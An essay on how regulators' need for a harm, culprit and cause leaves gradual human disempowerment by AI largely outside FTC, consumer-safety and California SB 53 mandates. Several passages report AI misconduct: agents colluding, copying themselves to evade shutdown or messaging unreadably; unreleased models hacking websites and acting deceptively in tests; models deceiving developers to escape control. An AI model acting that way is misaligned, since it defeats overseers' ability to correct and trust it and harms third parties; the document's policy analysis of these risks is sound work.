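# Why regulators need a harm, a culprit and a cause, and what that leaves out: the gradual loss of human influence to AI

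## Slow loss of human influence and what a regulator may act on

A regulator is a public body with legal power over some part of economic or public life. It can inspect, order, fine or forbid, but only within its mandate (or remit), the statutory terms that set out what it may or must act on, and against whom. A court can strike down an order that falls outside the mandate. Mandates differ widely between fields, but most assume that there is an identifiable harm or harmful event, that some party is responsible for it, and that a causal chain runs from that party to the harm.

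Gradual disempowerment would fit these premises badly. It is the slow loss of people's collective influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces human participation in them. It could happen through a long series of lawful and useful handovers to AI, without a crime, an accident or even a bad product. A regulator's power to act on it depends on the wording of its mandate, which legislators mostly chose with other problems in mind.

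### A faulty heater

Consumer safety law shows the premises most plainly. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) is responsible for protecting the public from "unreasonable risk of injury" from consumer products. In 2026 Vornado recalled about 255,000 small tower heaters. Cleveland 19's *Space heaters sold nationwide at Kohl’s, Amazon, Bed Bath & Beyond recalled* (2026) reports that the fan blade can come off the motor shaft, which makes the heater overheat and melts parts inside it that can then ignite. CPSC's *Vornado Air Recalls SRTH Small Room Tower Heaters Due to Fire Hazard* lists 32 reports of overheating, including eight of fire and one of smoke inhalation. It names Vornado Air of Andover, Kansas, as the importer and offers buyers a full refund.

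The harm here is fire, the responsible party is the importer, and the cause is the loose fan blade. Lawyers would call the unreasonable risk of injury the trigger, the fact someone must show before a legal duty or power applies. The importer is the regulated actor, the kind of person or body that has duties under the statute.

Vornado's heaters were on sale for almost thirteen years, and the overheating reports come to about one for every 8,000 heaters. The harm was rare, but the heaters were still recalled. The CPSC need not wait for injuries either, because its mandate covers risk, though a risk of injury is still a risk of something definite that a doctor or a fire brigade would recognise. The heaters came from a factory in China, but this didn't prevent the recall because an importer in Kansas could answer for them. To that extent, a legislature can create a responsible party by deciding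 who has to answer, just as an investigator can find one.

There are good reasons for laws to require a harm, a culprit and a cause. Whoever pays for a recall has a right to ask why, and the regulator can answer by pointing to the causal chain. The chain also shows the regulator what to order, such as removing the heaters from people's houses, and when to stop. Without a definite harm, an official could ban anything they disliked, and a court would have no standard for judging the ban. The requirements therefore protect the public from regulators as well as from dangerous products, and anyone who wants to loosen them to address a larger danger has to say what would replace that protection.

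### How people might lose influence that nobody takes from them

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper for the International Conference on Machine Learning, argued that societies could lose control of their own institutions without an AI takeover or a sudden jump in what AI can do. In their account, economies, cultures and states have served people tolerably well partly because people control them explicitly, by voting and choosing what to buy, but mostly because these systems could not run without people.

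The economy has needed workers, and workers could bargain, strike or leave. They also spent their wages, so firms did well by making things that people wanted. The state has needed taxpayers, soldiers and clerks. A government that treats them badly enough gets less tax, worse soldiers and clerks who work slowly, so even an unfriendly government has a reason to keep them fairly content. Culture has needed human writers, musicians and editors, and human audiences to pass their work on.

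AI weakens this influence simply by being a good substitute for people. Once a system does a clerk's work more cheaply, the employer no longer needs the clerk, who loses the power to refuse along with the job. Kulveit and colleagues expect the same to happen across labour, economic decisions, culture and the state, which could become very efficient while people took less and less part in running it.

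The losses also reinforce one another. Suppose firms replace so many staff that a government gets its revenue mainly from a few highly automated companies and very little from taxes on wages. The government then has more reason to listen to those companies than to voters without jobs, and it writes rules that make automation easier. AI-produced news and entertainment present the arrangement as normal, voters become less likely to object, and firms replace more staff. People can still vote and shop throughout, but their votes and purchases have less and less effect.

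*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), an analysis of the routes by which AI could end humanity or its control over its own future, distinguishes sensible delegation from permanent disempowerment by whether people can still change the arrangement. People delegate decisions all the time and keep the ability to change the goals, the rules or the delegate. Permanent disempowerment requires that they lose both their influence and every realistic means of getting it back, though they might stay numerous and prosperous throughout. This distinction is hard for a regulator to apply because it depends on whether people will be able to regain their influence later, which an inspector can't observe when a ministry signs a contract to hand work over.

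All of this is a forecast and a hypothesis. Nobody has observed a society going through the process, and the conference published the argument as a position paper, a format for defending a view. Confidence in it varies widely. David Duvenaud, a co-author and computer scientist at the University of Toronto, told Wiblin in August 2025 that his personal estimate of the probability of "doom" by 2100, meaning the destruction of much of what humanity values, was 70 to 80%.

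Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, thinks the scenario is unlikely to unfold as described because it includes too little sociology. Jedlička objects that it counts only the feedback that makes matters worse and leaves out conflict, political mobilisation and the ordinary human tendency to push back, so that society slides towards catastrophe "without meaningful opposition". The objection seems right as far as it goes. It makes the forecast less certain, and the forecast may well be wrong. But regulation is one of the main ways an alarmed society pushes back, and regulators can act only within their mandates. If those mandates do not cover slow change of this kind, one of the sources of opposition that Jedlička relies on is weaker than it looks.

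The nearest thing to a measurement concerns individuals. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, used an automated tool to rate 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, the AI model made by the company Anthropic. They looked for signs that a user might come away with false beliefs, with value judgements that were not really the user's own, or with actions at odds with the user's values. Severe cases of the commonest type, distorted beliefs, turned up in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In conversations that users had sent in as feedback, moderate and severe cases together became more frequent between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people sending feedback may have changed. (Two of the four authors worked at Anthropic, and the other two had also signed the paper by Kulveit and colleagues.)

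None of this tests the forecast. Sharma and colleagues describe societal disempowerment as more permanent, structural and pervasive than what they measured. They also do not count the loss of a skill as disempowering unless people needed that skill to see the world accurately or to act on their values. Civil servants could forget how to run a pension system even if all their exchanges with an AI were accurate and polite.

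### Harm to a person, to a group and to a society

Smuha (2021), *Beyond the individual*, offers the most useful vocabulary for describing what sort of harm it would be if the forecast came true. Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven in Belgium, treats harm as the wrongful setback of an interest and distinguishes harms by whose interest it is. The example is a facial-recognition system biased against people of colour. Each person it discriminates against suffers individual harm. Collective harm is the sum of these individual harms, even if the people affected are strangers to one another. Societal harm is damage to an interest of society at large, over and above that sum. Here, that interest is living in a society that treats its citizens equally, which everybody shares, including people the system never scans.

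European law mostly responds to AI-related harm by giving rights to individuals, who must then go to court. To have standing, the right to bring a case, they must usually have suffered a personal injury that the defendant caused. Smuha finds three obstacles. The knowledge gap problem is that people often do not know an AI system has wronged them, because they can see neither how it works nor where an organisation uses it, and those who do suspect it will struggle to prove the causal link. The threshold problem is that a harm somebody has noticed may still be too small to justify the cost of a challenge. The egocentrism problem arises when people consent to a practice, or put up with it, because they gain something from it, and so seem to waive a protection whose loss also affects others.

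Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. If people like what reduces their influence, a legal system that waits for them to complain will be slow to act.

These obstacles apply to private lawsuits. A regulator with inspectors and a budget can avoid some of them, because it can demand documents, add up small losses and act even if the people affected agreed to the practice. It is less effective when harm is delayed or cumulative, which Smuha also lists as features of societal harm. The damage tends to appear long after an organisation starts using the system and to build up over many repetitions, so each contributor can truthfully say their own part was small. Diffuse harm is harm spread so thinly over people, time and contributors that no single act or victim stands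 out.

It is also hard to find a responsible party when many people contributed, a difficulty known as the problem of "many hands". Smuha finds this problem among the components of an AI system, among the people inside an organisation that uses the system, and across the network of organisations that use it. Smuha borrows remedies from environmental law because pollution shares several of these features.

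Even this wider notion of harm may be too narrow to cover gradual disempowerment. In each of Smuha's examples, the societal harm involves a wrong to some individual, such as discrimination, manipulation or an unjust official decision. A useful handover to AI need not have any such victim. The definition also requires that the setback be *wrongful*. If a ministry lawfully buys a system that works, it is hard to say whom the ministry wrongs, and its defenders could reply that society has merely changed its mind about how to get things done. So it remains open whether a lawful loss of influence counts as a harm before it becomes irreversible.

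### The handover example

This invented example deliberately leaves out everything a lawyer would normally look for. Over ten years, a country's ministries, banks, employers and newsrooms hand more and more of their decisions to AI systems bought from five suppliers. The ministries begin with benefit claims, the banks with loans, the employers with hiring and rosters, and the newsrooms with summaries before moving on to whole articles. Each handover is lawful and saves money, and the systems work as specified. By the tenth year, officials cannot do their work without the systems, and wage taxes make up a smaller share of public revenue. AI writes most political news and also ranks it, which determines what readers see first.

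When work is first handed over to AI, a regulator may find no harm to act on. Suppose a benefits ministry brings in a system that decides simple claims in a minute, where a clerk took three weeks. A regulator could identify a responsible party and trace the short causal chain from purchase to result, but the result is that claimants get their money sooner.

By year ten the officials' dependence looks more like a harm, at least to anyone who thinks a ministry should be able to change its supplier or its policy, but it is hard to identify a responsible party. No minister decided that the staff should forget how to assess a claim. Clerks retired, ministries left their posts empty in one budget after another, and eventually nobody was left who could train a newcomer. The five suppliers sold what the ministries asked for, and each can blame the other four.

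Causation is hardest to establish in the tax figures. The change is measurable, and with some patience one could list the contributors. But the usual legal test of cause is whether the harm would have happened without the defendant's act. The share of tax that comes from wages would hardly differ without any one employer's decision to automate, though it would be very different without all of them. A test that works well for one heater and one fire therefore clears every member of a group that together produced the whole effect. Courts do make exceptions where several parties contribute to an injury, but those exceptions still require an injury, and a smaller wage-tax share injures nobody in particular.

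All the premises are doubtful in the case of news. Every article may be accurate. Readers chose the service because it is quick and free, which is an everyday example of the egocentrism problem. If public debate narrows over the decade, one could blame the newsrooms, the firms behind the ranking systems or the readers' own habits. These causes are hard to separate, because readers click on what the ranking shows them and the ranking adjusts to their clicks.

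The government needs wage-earners less than it did, for both their taxes and their labour. The government and the public also learn about each other through systems from the same suppliers. Kulveit and colleagues would worry about these changes in combination. Elections continue, but the winners have fewer reasons to respond to voters, and nobody can say exactly when that changed.

Over ten years, some of the systems in the example will surely go wrong: they will refuse benefits to the wrong people, leak bank records or break down for a week. Regulators could act on every such incident. But the loss of influence in the example comes from systems that work, and a regulator who makes a benefits system fairer and more reliable removes a reason for not using it. Enforcement against faults could therefore leave the handovers on course or even speed them up.

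### Risk analysts and the same gap

AI risk researchers have similar trouble classifying such cases. In *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, Chin (2025) sorted six kinds of catastrophe by properties such as intent, number of agents and type of causal path. Chin classified cyberattacks and attacks with biological or similar weapons as intentional and linear, with a single agent, but gradual loss of control as unintentional and non-linear, with many agents and no single defining event.

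The difference matters for prevention because a developer can try to keep a model from helping with a pathogen, but in the gradual case the hazard is that AI does many ordinary jobs well, which is what customers pay for. Chin therefore places most prevention after development, in how society adopts AI. Chin's historical parallel, the flash crash of 6 May 2010, is less convincing. US share indices fell and rebounded in under half an hour, temporarily erasing almost $1 trillion of market value. Years of automation had helped create the conditions for the crash, but it had a date and a size, and investigators traced it to one large sell order and the automated selling that followed, which makes it much closer to the heater example than to the handover example.

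Paz (2025), in *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm*, finds the same weakness in AI rules that grade systems by risk. These rules are based on the assumptions that officials can list the harms in advance and that causes lead to effects along stable paths. Paz instead expects the most serious harms to arise late, from interactions between many parties, and partly in response to the rules themselves. Paz argues mainly from the general theory of complex systems, so the paper gives reason to doubt any particular law but doesn't establish whether that law fails.

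*Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) sets out a framework, funded by Australia's federal industry department, for organisations whose AI agents interact with one another. (An agent here is a language model that plans, acts and checks the outcome in a loop.) The framework covers unusual failures such as collusion between agents, agents that copy themselves and evade shutdown, and messages between agents that humans can no longer read. Under the heading "Diffuse societal impacts", it explicitly excludes effects that arise "not from any single attributable failure, but in aggregate". Reid and colleagues call the result "a gradual human disempowerment". In their description, much as in the handover example, every step can look reasonable and be well controlled while the steps together take influence away from people.

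This exclusion follows from the framework's purpose, which is to match risks to whoever is in a position to act on them. A company whose agents are behaving well has no failure to correct. Reid and colleagues also explain that companies are unlikely to take up the matter unasked, because non-economic losses, such as the loss of people's power to direct their own lives, "register weakly in a corporate-risk lens". They list harms with "no decisive contributor" among the gaps they leave to legal scholars and regulators, though regulators' mandates mostly require a contributor.

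## The US Federal Trade Commission: proof of injury before action

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, could once act without proving injury. It used that power ambitiously in the 1970s, and Congress then took most of it away. This largely explains why mandates tend to end up requiring a harm, a responsible party and a cause, even when legislators start with something broader.

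### From immoral practices to injured consumers

Congress created the FTC in 1914 to stop "unfair methods of competition", and deliberately did not list them because any list would soon have gone out of date. In 1938 it added a ban on "unfair or deceptive acts or practices", so that the agency could protect consumers as well as rival firms. Deception was fairly easy to recognise, but the Act did not define unfairness, and according to Beales, a former director of the FTC's consumer protection bureau, the agency did not try to distinguish the two before 1964.

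The FTC defined unfairness that year, while making a rule on cigarette advertising. It would consider whether a practice offended public policy, whether it was "immoral, unethical, oppressive, or unscrupulous", and whether it substantially injured consumers, competitors or other businesses. The Supreme Court mentioned these criteria with apparent approval in 1972, in a side remark in *FTC v. Sperry & Hutchinson*, and the FTC concluded that meeting any one of them was enough. On that reading, it could act without showing injury. A commissioner who believed that automated newsrooms offended a public policy in favour of self-government could at least have opened a case.

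In 1978 the FTC proposed to restrict television advertising to children. Its staff wanted to end all advertising to children too young to understand its purpose, and advertising of the most sugary foods to somewhat older children. Beales describes the plan as a ban on all advertising directed to children, and objects that the FTC based it on the immorality of the practice and on general policies of protecting the young. The chairman, Michael Pertschuk, also suggested that the agency could use unfairness against polluters, tax cheats and employers of illegal immigrants, which would seem to leave few limits on what it could regulate.

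A *Washington Post* editorial called the FTC the "National Nanny". Congress refused to fund the agency, which closed for several days. In 1980 Congress barred it from using unfairness as a basis for rules on children's advertising, and did not reauthorise the agency for another fourteen years.

In December 1980 the FTC conceded a narrower standard for unfair practices in a letter to two senators, which all five commissioners signed, including Pertschuk. This policy statement made unjustified consumer injury the FTC's main concern and set three tests: the injury had to be substantial, consumers could not reasonably have avoided it, and the benefits of the practice could not outweigh it. The commissioners dropped immorality as a criterion, calling it "largely duplicative" because truly unscrupulous conduct nearly always injures someone or breaks an established policy. They kept public policy,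 mostly as evidence of injury. In 1994 Congress wrote the three tests into the FTC Act as Section 5(n) and further restricted the use of public policy.

Beales, an official who favoured the injury test, tells the story as one of rise, fall and recovery. A defender of the 1978 proposal could answer that advertisers lobbied because they had money at stake. But the commissioners who signed the letter, including the man most closely associated with the broad power, conceded that uncertainty about the word "unfair" had been "honestly troublesome" for some businesses.

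### The wording of Section 5(n)

Under Section 5(n), in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 45* (2018), the FTC has "no authority" to declare a practice unlawful as unfair unless the practice meets every part of the test.

For a practice to be unfair, there must be "substantial injury to consumers". The FTC explained in 1980 that this usually means lost money, though unwarranted risks to health and safety also count. Trivial and speculative harms don't count, and emotional harm ordinarily doesn't either. An injury may still be substantial if it does a little harm to a great many people. In 1986, the FTC found that the pest-control company Orkin had acted unfairly by raising the annual fee on 207,000 contracts that had fixed the fee for life. Each customer lost about seven dollars a year, and Orkin took in more than $7.5 million. So the law can deal with one kind of diffuse harm,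 in which many people each lose a little, provided that a single company caused it.

The practice must also be one that "causes or is likely to cause" the injury. Because "likely" is enough, the FTC can act before anyone is hurt. International Harvester made tractors whose fuel could spurt from the tank and catch fire, though the accident rate was below 0.001%. The FTC held that the company's silence about the danger was unfair, because the injuries were severe, a warning would have cost very little, and farmers had no other way to find out.

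The injury must be one that consumers could not reasonably have avoided. The FTC generally expects buyers to protect themselves by choosing something else, and steps in when a seller obstructs that choice. One furnace company's salesmen took customers' furnaces apart for inspection, then refused to reassemble them until the customers agreed to buy. Beales contrasts such cases with fast food and fast cars, which may do more harm than good but which people choose knowing roughly what they are getting. Beales argues that if anyone overrules that choice, it should be Congress.

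Even an unavoidable injury is lawful if benefits to consumers or to competition outweigh it. In weighing the two, the FTC also counts the burdens its remedy would impose, including paperwork and weaker incentives to innovate. It may treat established public policies as evidence, but not as the "primary basis" for a finding of unfairness, so it cannot find a practice unfair simply because it is bad for democracy.

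### The handover example under Section 5(n)

Suppose the country in the handover example is the United States. Section 5 would not cover two of the four groups that hand work to AI, the banks and the ministries. It applies to "persons, partnerships, or corporations" and exempts banks. A federal appeals court held in 1990 that a state acting as a sovereign is not a "person" under the Act. That leaves the employers, the newsrooms and the five suppliers.

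None of their customers has lost money. The ministry that depends on its supplier may pay much more later if the supplier raises its prices, but a possible price rise is speculative, and the FTC said in 1980 that it was not concerned with speculative harms. Employees who lose their jobs to software suffer a real loss, but they suffer it as workers and not as consumers. Citizens who lose influence over their government are not acting as consumers either.

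The causation requirement is not met because no single employer's automation makes a noticeable difference, as the wage-tax figures show. Orkin raised 207,000 fees with one decision, but here separate firms make thousands of decisions, and Section 5(n) has no provision for adding up their conduct.

Whether readers can avoid the injury changes over time. In the second year, a reader who dislikes AI-written news can subscribe to a paper written by people. By the tenth year there may be no such paper, and the reader could truthfully say that the loss was unavoidable. But no single newsroom removed the alternative, which disappeared because each one switched to AI when it suited.

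The benefits are the biggest difficulty for anyone hoping to use this law. Benefits such as lower prices and shorter waits come immediately, and economists can count them. Any loss of collective influence would come later, and the test offers no way to weigh it against a cheaper loan or a free newspaper. Widening the definition of injury would therefore not be enough. Congress would also have to decide how much weight to give influence relative to convenience, and whether people who accepted the convenience may complain.

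Herrine, in the *Yale Journal on Regulation*, proposes a broader reading, in which the substantial injury test guards against domination. In political philosophy, domination means living at the mercy of someone else's unchecked power, whether or not they use it. This reading would help with the five suppliers, because dependence on them could count as an injury before any price went up. It helps less with the rest of the example, where no one in particular holds the power that people have lost. The limit on public policy may also be a legal obstacle to this reading.

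### LabMD and harm without a visible victim

The dispute over what counts as injury peaked in a case about LabMD, a small cancer-testing laboratory. In 2005 someone, presumably the billing manager, installed the music-sharing program LimeWire on the manager's work computer, against company policy. The program exposed a 1,718-page file with names, birth dates, social security numbers and test codes for about 9,300 patients. In 2008 a data-security firm, Tiversa, downloaded the file and tried to sell LabMD its services, falsely claiming that others were searching for the file and copying it. When LabMD refused, Tiversa gave the file to the FTC.

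Nobody ever showed that a patient had suffered identity theft, or that a stranger with bad intentions had opened the file. The FTC's own administrative judge dismissed the case in 2015 for lack of injury. The commissioners reversed that decision in July 2016. They held that the disclosure of sensitive medical information was a substantial injury in itself, and that the exposure was likely to cause further injury. According to WilmerHale's *LabMD opinion reverses ALJ decision, articulates standard for substantial injury*, they based the second finding on the principle from the tractor case that a small chance of harm could be enough if the harm was severe enough.

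The Eleventh Circuit doubted both grounds when it suspended the order that November, in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission* (2016). The judges thought it unclear whether Section 5(n) covers intangible harm at all, and pointed to what the FTC itself had written in 1980 about subjective and speculative harms. They also refused to read "likely" to include "something that has a low likelihood", however severe the consequence. This reading would make it hard for the FTC to act against gradual disempowerment, which is intangible in its early stages and which many informed people think improbable.

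The court never settled the matter. Judge Tjoflat (2018), in *LabMD, Inc. v. Federal Trade Commission*, assumed for the sake of argument that LabMD's poor security was unfair, but struck down the order because it told the company to maintain a "reasonably designed" security program without saying what the program should contain. Tjoflat described a hypothetical dispute in which the FTC complains that the company has failed to install some safeguard, each side brings an equally qualified expert, and the order gives the judge no basis for choosing between them. If the judge sides with the FTC, the agency can keep returning with further safeguards until the court is managing the company. A firm that breached such an order faced penalties of up to $41,484 per day.

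Tjoflat also held that injury is not enough, and that an unfair practice must offend a standard already established in a statute, the Constitution or the common law (the rules judges build up case by case). This is hard to reconcile with the 1980 statement, in which the FTC said that injury alone could be enough. At least one federal appeals court would therefore require both an injury and an existing legal wrong, and the handover example has neither.

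LabMD had closed in January 2014, blaming the cost of the investigation. It had less than $5,000 in cash when the court suspended the order. People who distrust the FTC understandably cite the case as a warning, but more than 9,000 patients had not been told that their records were exposed.

### Reasons for tying officials to injury

The demand for specific orders rests on fair notice, the principle that people should be able to find out what the law forbids before they are punished. Fair notice is hard to give when harm is diffuse. Suppose an official decides that automation in a region has gone too far and fines the fortieth employer to replace its payroll office. That employer did what the first thirty-nine had done lawfully, and it could not have known that it was the fortieth or that forty was the limit. A legislature can solve the problem by writing a definite rule, such as a limit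 set in advance or a requirement that every ministry keep, say, two hundred trained claims assessors. Fair notice is therefore an objection to a vague power to prevent disempowerment, but much less of one to concrete duties.

A second body of law limits how much power Congress can hand to an agency. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required Congress to give agencies an "intelligible principle" to follow when they make rules. The requirement is mild. The Court has used it to strike down statutes only in 1935, and declined to strike one down in 2025 in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*. One of the 1935 cases, *Schechter Poultry*, concerned industry codes of "fair competition". The justices contrasted these codes with the FTC's power over unfair methods of competition, which was also vaguely worded but was easier to justify because it came with complaints, hearings, findings of fact and court review.

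Two newer doctrines constrain the FTC more. Under the major questions doctrine, which the Supreme Court applied in *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), an agency needs clear authority from Congress to decide matters of vast economic and political significance. An FTC order to slow the automation of office work would surely qualify. In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Court ended *Chevron* deference, the practice of accepting an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The LabMD judges doubted the FTC's reading in 2016 even though *Chevron* still applied, and judges today would owe that reading less deference. Congress can still expressly give an agency discretion, and the word "unfair" may do so, but judges now decide the limits of that discretion.

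Congress could still pass a law against the loss of human influence, but these limits prevent an agency from reading one into an existing statute.

Courts also need something to review. In LabMD, a judge could ask whether anyone had downloaded the file, who it was and what they did with it. In *MetLife v. FSOC* (2016), a court overturned another agency's decision after closely examining the reasons for it. If the charge were that a product had reduced humanity's collective influence, it is not obvious what evidence a company could offer in its defence, and a charge that nobody can rebut gives the official who brings it a great deal of power.

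That power would be most dangerous when applied to opinion. The commissioners promised in 1980 not to ban an advertisement merely because it offended some viewers' tastes or social beliefs. In the handover example, public debate narrows as AI comes to write and rank the news. An official told to correct this would have to decide what a properly wide debate includes, and governments have strong views about that. The same official could also hold back almost any useful invention, because every major invention reduces someone's influence.

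*Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson's January 2026 article in a Harvard law journal, makes this case at length. It describes a pattern in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate. The Catholic Church first welcomed the printing press as a "divine art" and later saw it as a threat to its authority. Novels, comic books, film and video games each caused a panic too. Dickinson argues that early laws tend to guess wrongly, because legislators cannot know how a technology will develop, and that the largest companies are best placed to shape those laws and bear their cost. When Mississippi required social media platforms to verify users' ages, the small platform Bluesky withdrew from the state. The alternative is to rely on existing general law, such as liability for injuries, contract, due process and criminal law, and let judges apply it to new facts case by case.

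This is a persuasive warning about haste, and the FTC's own experience in 1978 supports it. But judges can adapt the common law only in cases that somebody brings. Dickinson writes that "harm is still harm", which is true of a deepfake used for fraud, where the victim knows what happened and can find a lawyer. No one in the handover example has such a case, so judges would have no occasion to develop the law.

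### Who may sue

Federal courts enforce that limit through standing. In *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), environmental groups challenged a rule that spared US agencies from checking whether projects they funded abroad threatened endangered species. Two members had travelled to Egypt and Sri Lanka to see the animals' habitats and meant to go back "some day". The Supreme Court held that this was not enough. To bring a case, a plaintiff must meet conditions that match the three premises: the injury must be concrete, personal, and either actual or imminent; it must be traceable to the defendant's conduct; and a court must be able to remedy it.

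*TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) concerned a credit bureau that had marked people as possible matches for a government list of terrorists and drug traffickers by comparing only first and last names. Sergio Ramirez found out when a car dealer refused to sell him a car. He sued on behalf of 8,185 people with the same kind of alert, and a jury awarded them more than $60 million. The Supreme Court held, by five votes to four, that only the 1,853 whose reports TransUnion had sent to businesses during the period at issue could recover damages for the inaccurate files. The other 6,332 had the same false alert in files that nobody outside the company had seen. Justice Kavanaugh compared this to an insulting letter that its writer leaves in a desk drawer.

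If a false terrorist alert in a person's own credit file is not a concrete enough injury to sue over, a small share in a society's reduced influence over its government is unlikely to count as one. The Supreme Court has also long refused to hear complaints that a plaintiff shares equally with everyone else.

But standing limits private suits in federal court, not agencies. State courts have their own rules, and the FTC does not have to show that it was injured before it acts against a company. Kavanaugh relied on this difference, reasoning that private plaintiffs, unlike officials, do not answer to the public for how they enforce the law. If its mandate allows, a regulator can therefore act on injuries spread too thinly for any one person to sue over, as the FTC did with Orkin. The FTC's obstacle is Section 5(n), which Congress could amend.

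Standing does affect regulators indirectly. A company that receives an order can nearly always challenge it in court, because the order harms the company. People who think the regulator should have acted usually cannot sue, although a state was able to over greenhouse gases in *Massachusetts v. EPA*. An agency lawyer weighing a doubtful case will notice that most of the lawsuits come from companies objecting to orders.

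### A problem that belongs to several regulators

William Buzbee's *Recognizing the Regulatory Commons* (2003) explains why agencies may leave a problem alone even when several of them could act on part of it. The idea borrows from the tragedy of the commons, in which herders ruin a shared pasture because each gains from grazing more animals and bears only a fraction of the damage. In Buzbee's version, regulators neglect a shared problem because an agency that takes it on bears the full burden of staffing, lawsuits and political trouble, while everyone shares the benefit and the credit. Voters do not know which agency to blame for doing nothing, so no agency faces much pressure to act. Urban sprawl is one of Buzbee's examples. Town councils, road builders, tax authorities and environmental agencies all influence it, but no one has the job of dealing with it.

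In the handover example, a banking supervisor could look at the loans, a labour department at the hiring, and auditors at the ministries' contracts. Each would see a modest improvement in its own field, but none would have a record of the combined effect on people's influence.

In 1980 the FTC gave the example of a petition it had turned down for a rule on labelling aerosol propellants. It said it had declined because scientific and legislative bodies with better expertise or clearer authority were already studying whether fluorocarbons were safe. Deference did no harm here, because other federal agencies had the authority to act and in 1978 banned fluorocarbon propellants from most aerosol cans. Buzbee's theory concerns cases where every agency defers and no other agency has that authority.

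### The inquiries into Anthropic and OpenAI

The FTC began investigating OpenAI and Anthropic in the summer of 2026, after a series of incidents. Walker (2026), in *AI safety fears put OpenAI and Anthropic in the FTC's crosshairs*, reported on 30 September that the investigation came amid scrutiny of security failures that the public had not known about. A spokesperson confirmed in CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* that the agency had subpoenaed both companies.

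On 14 October, the FTC sent AI companies demands for documents, each more than fifty pages long, covering security incidents, safeguards, privacy policies and marketing materials (Curi, 2026, *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents*). The FTC was responding to incidents in which unreleased models had hacked websites or behaved deceptively or aggressively in tests. OpenAI promised to "engage constructively" (Stanciuc, 2026, *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents*). On 26 October, the FTC also demanded testimony from Anthropic executives as part of an expanding investigation (Curi, 2026, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*).

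The FTC did not have to prove an injury before investigating, because Section 5(n) limits only what it may declare unlawful. If it goes further, it will need a legal theory. An unfairness case requires injury to consumers. A website owner whose site a model hacked is a victim, but perhaps not a consumer of anything the AI company sells, and the unreleased models had no customers. The FTC's request for marketing materials suggests a simpler route, which is to allege deception. The agency could compare what the companies told the public about safety with their own records. It also would not have to weigh benefits against harm, because the law presumes that misleading claims have no significant benefits.

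All of this depends on something having gone wrong, or on someone having said something untrue. Where neither has happened, the FTC can still gather information. Section 6(b) of its Act lets it require companies to report on their business even when it doesn't suspect them of an offence, and in September 2025 it used this power to question seven companies about companion chatbots. It could ask the five suppliers in the handover example how many employers and newsrooms could still manage without them. If hardly any could, the FTC could publish that finding, but Section 5(n) would give it no grounds to order the suppliers to change.

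## US frontier AI laws: catastrophe defined as a single incident

The FTC has to fit AI into a statute that Congress wrote for other trades, but California's legislators were writing a new law for AI and could choose a different kind of harm. Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, applies to the companies that train the most powerful AI models and imposes duties on them before anyone is hurt. But those duties mostly concern "catastrophic risk", and the legislature defined a catastrophe as the result of a single incident.

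### The definition in SB 53

Size determines whether SB 53 applies to a company. The law covers "frontier developers", which have trained or begun to train a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, counting any later fine-tuning. It places heavier duties on "large frontier developers", whose revenues also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A company can therefore tell from its computing records and accounts whether the law applies to it, and no official has to show that it has harmed anyone.

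California's SB 53 requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risk (AGORA's copy of the enacted text, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). The developer chooses its own methods and danger thresholds, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk determines which risks the framework must cover.

Under SB 53, the risk must be "foreseeable and material". The law doesn't define either word, but lawyers would normally take them to mean that a careful developer could anticipate the risk and that it is large enough to matter. A developer could argue that gradual disempowerment is still too speculative to qualify.

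The developer's work on, use of, or release of a frontier model must also "materially contribute" to the harm. This is easier to satisfy than the usual legal test of cause, because a model can contribute materially to a disaster that also required a terrorist and a careless laboratory. In the handover example, no single employer contributes much to the country's dependence on AI, but a supplier with a fifth of the market might. California's causation requirement is therefore easier to meet than the one in Section 5(n).

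The definition of catastrophe is much stricter about harm. It requires death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. Property can be intangible, but a fall in the value of shares doesn't count, so the losses in the 2010 flash crash would not have counted even if a frontier model had caused them.

The deaths or losses must arise from "a single incident" in which a frontier model does one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user.

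SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already publicly available in much the same form, and from harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to that harm. It also excludes risks from "lawful activity of the federal government". If the ministries in the handover example were US federal agencies, they could lawfully hand every decision to AI without creating a catastrophic risk as the law defines it.

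The exclusion would hardly matter, because the example falls outside the definition. Nobody dies, no property is lost, and the systems do what their users want. The ministries, banks, employers and newsrooms have no duties under SB 53 unless they train frontier models themselves. The five suppliers may well have duties, but these concern weapons, crimes and models that escape human control.

### Reports and penalties

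Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they have 24 hours to tell the police or another suitable authority.

Most of the incidents on the statutory list involve physical injury or a full catastrophe. One is unauthorised access to a model's weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour) that results in death or bodily injury. Another is loss of control that causes death or bodily injury, and a third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass. The exception is a model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls. The developer must report this even if nobody is hurt, provided that it happens outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and demonstrates a materially greater catastrophic risk.

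This definition leaves out some alarming events, perhaps including the hacks that prompted the FTC's 2026 inquiries. A hack that injured nobody and cost far less than $1 billion would probably not be reportable under SB 53 unless the model had also deceived its developer. The definition can therefore exclude sudden events with an obvious culprit, as well as slow changes without one.

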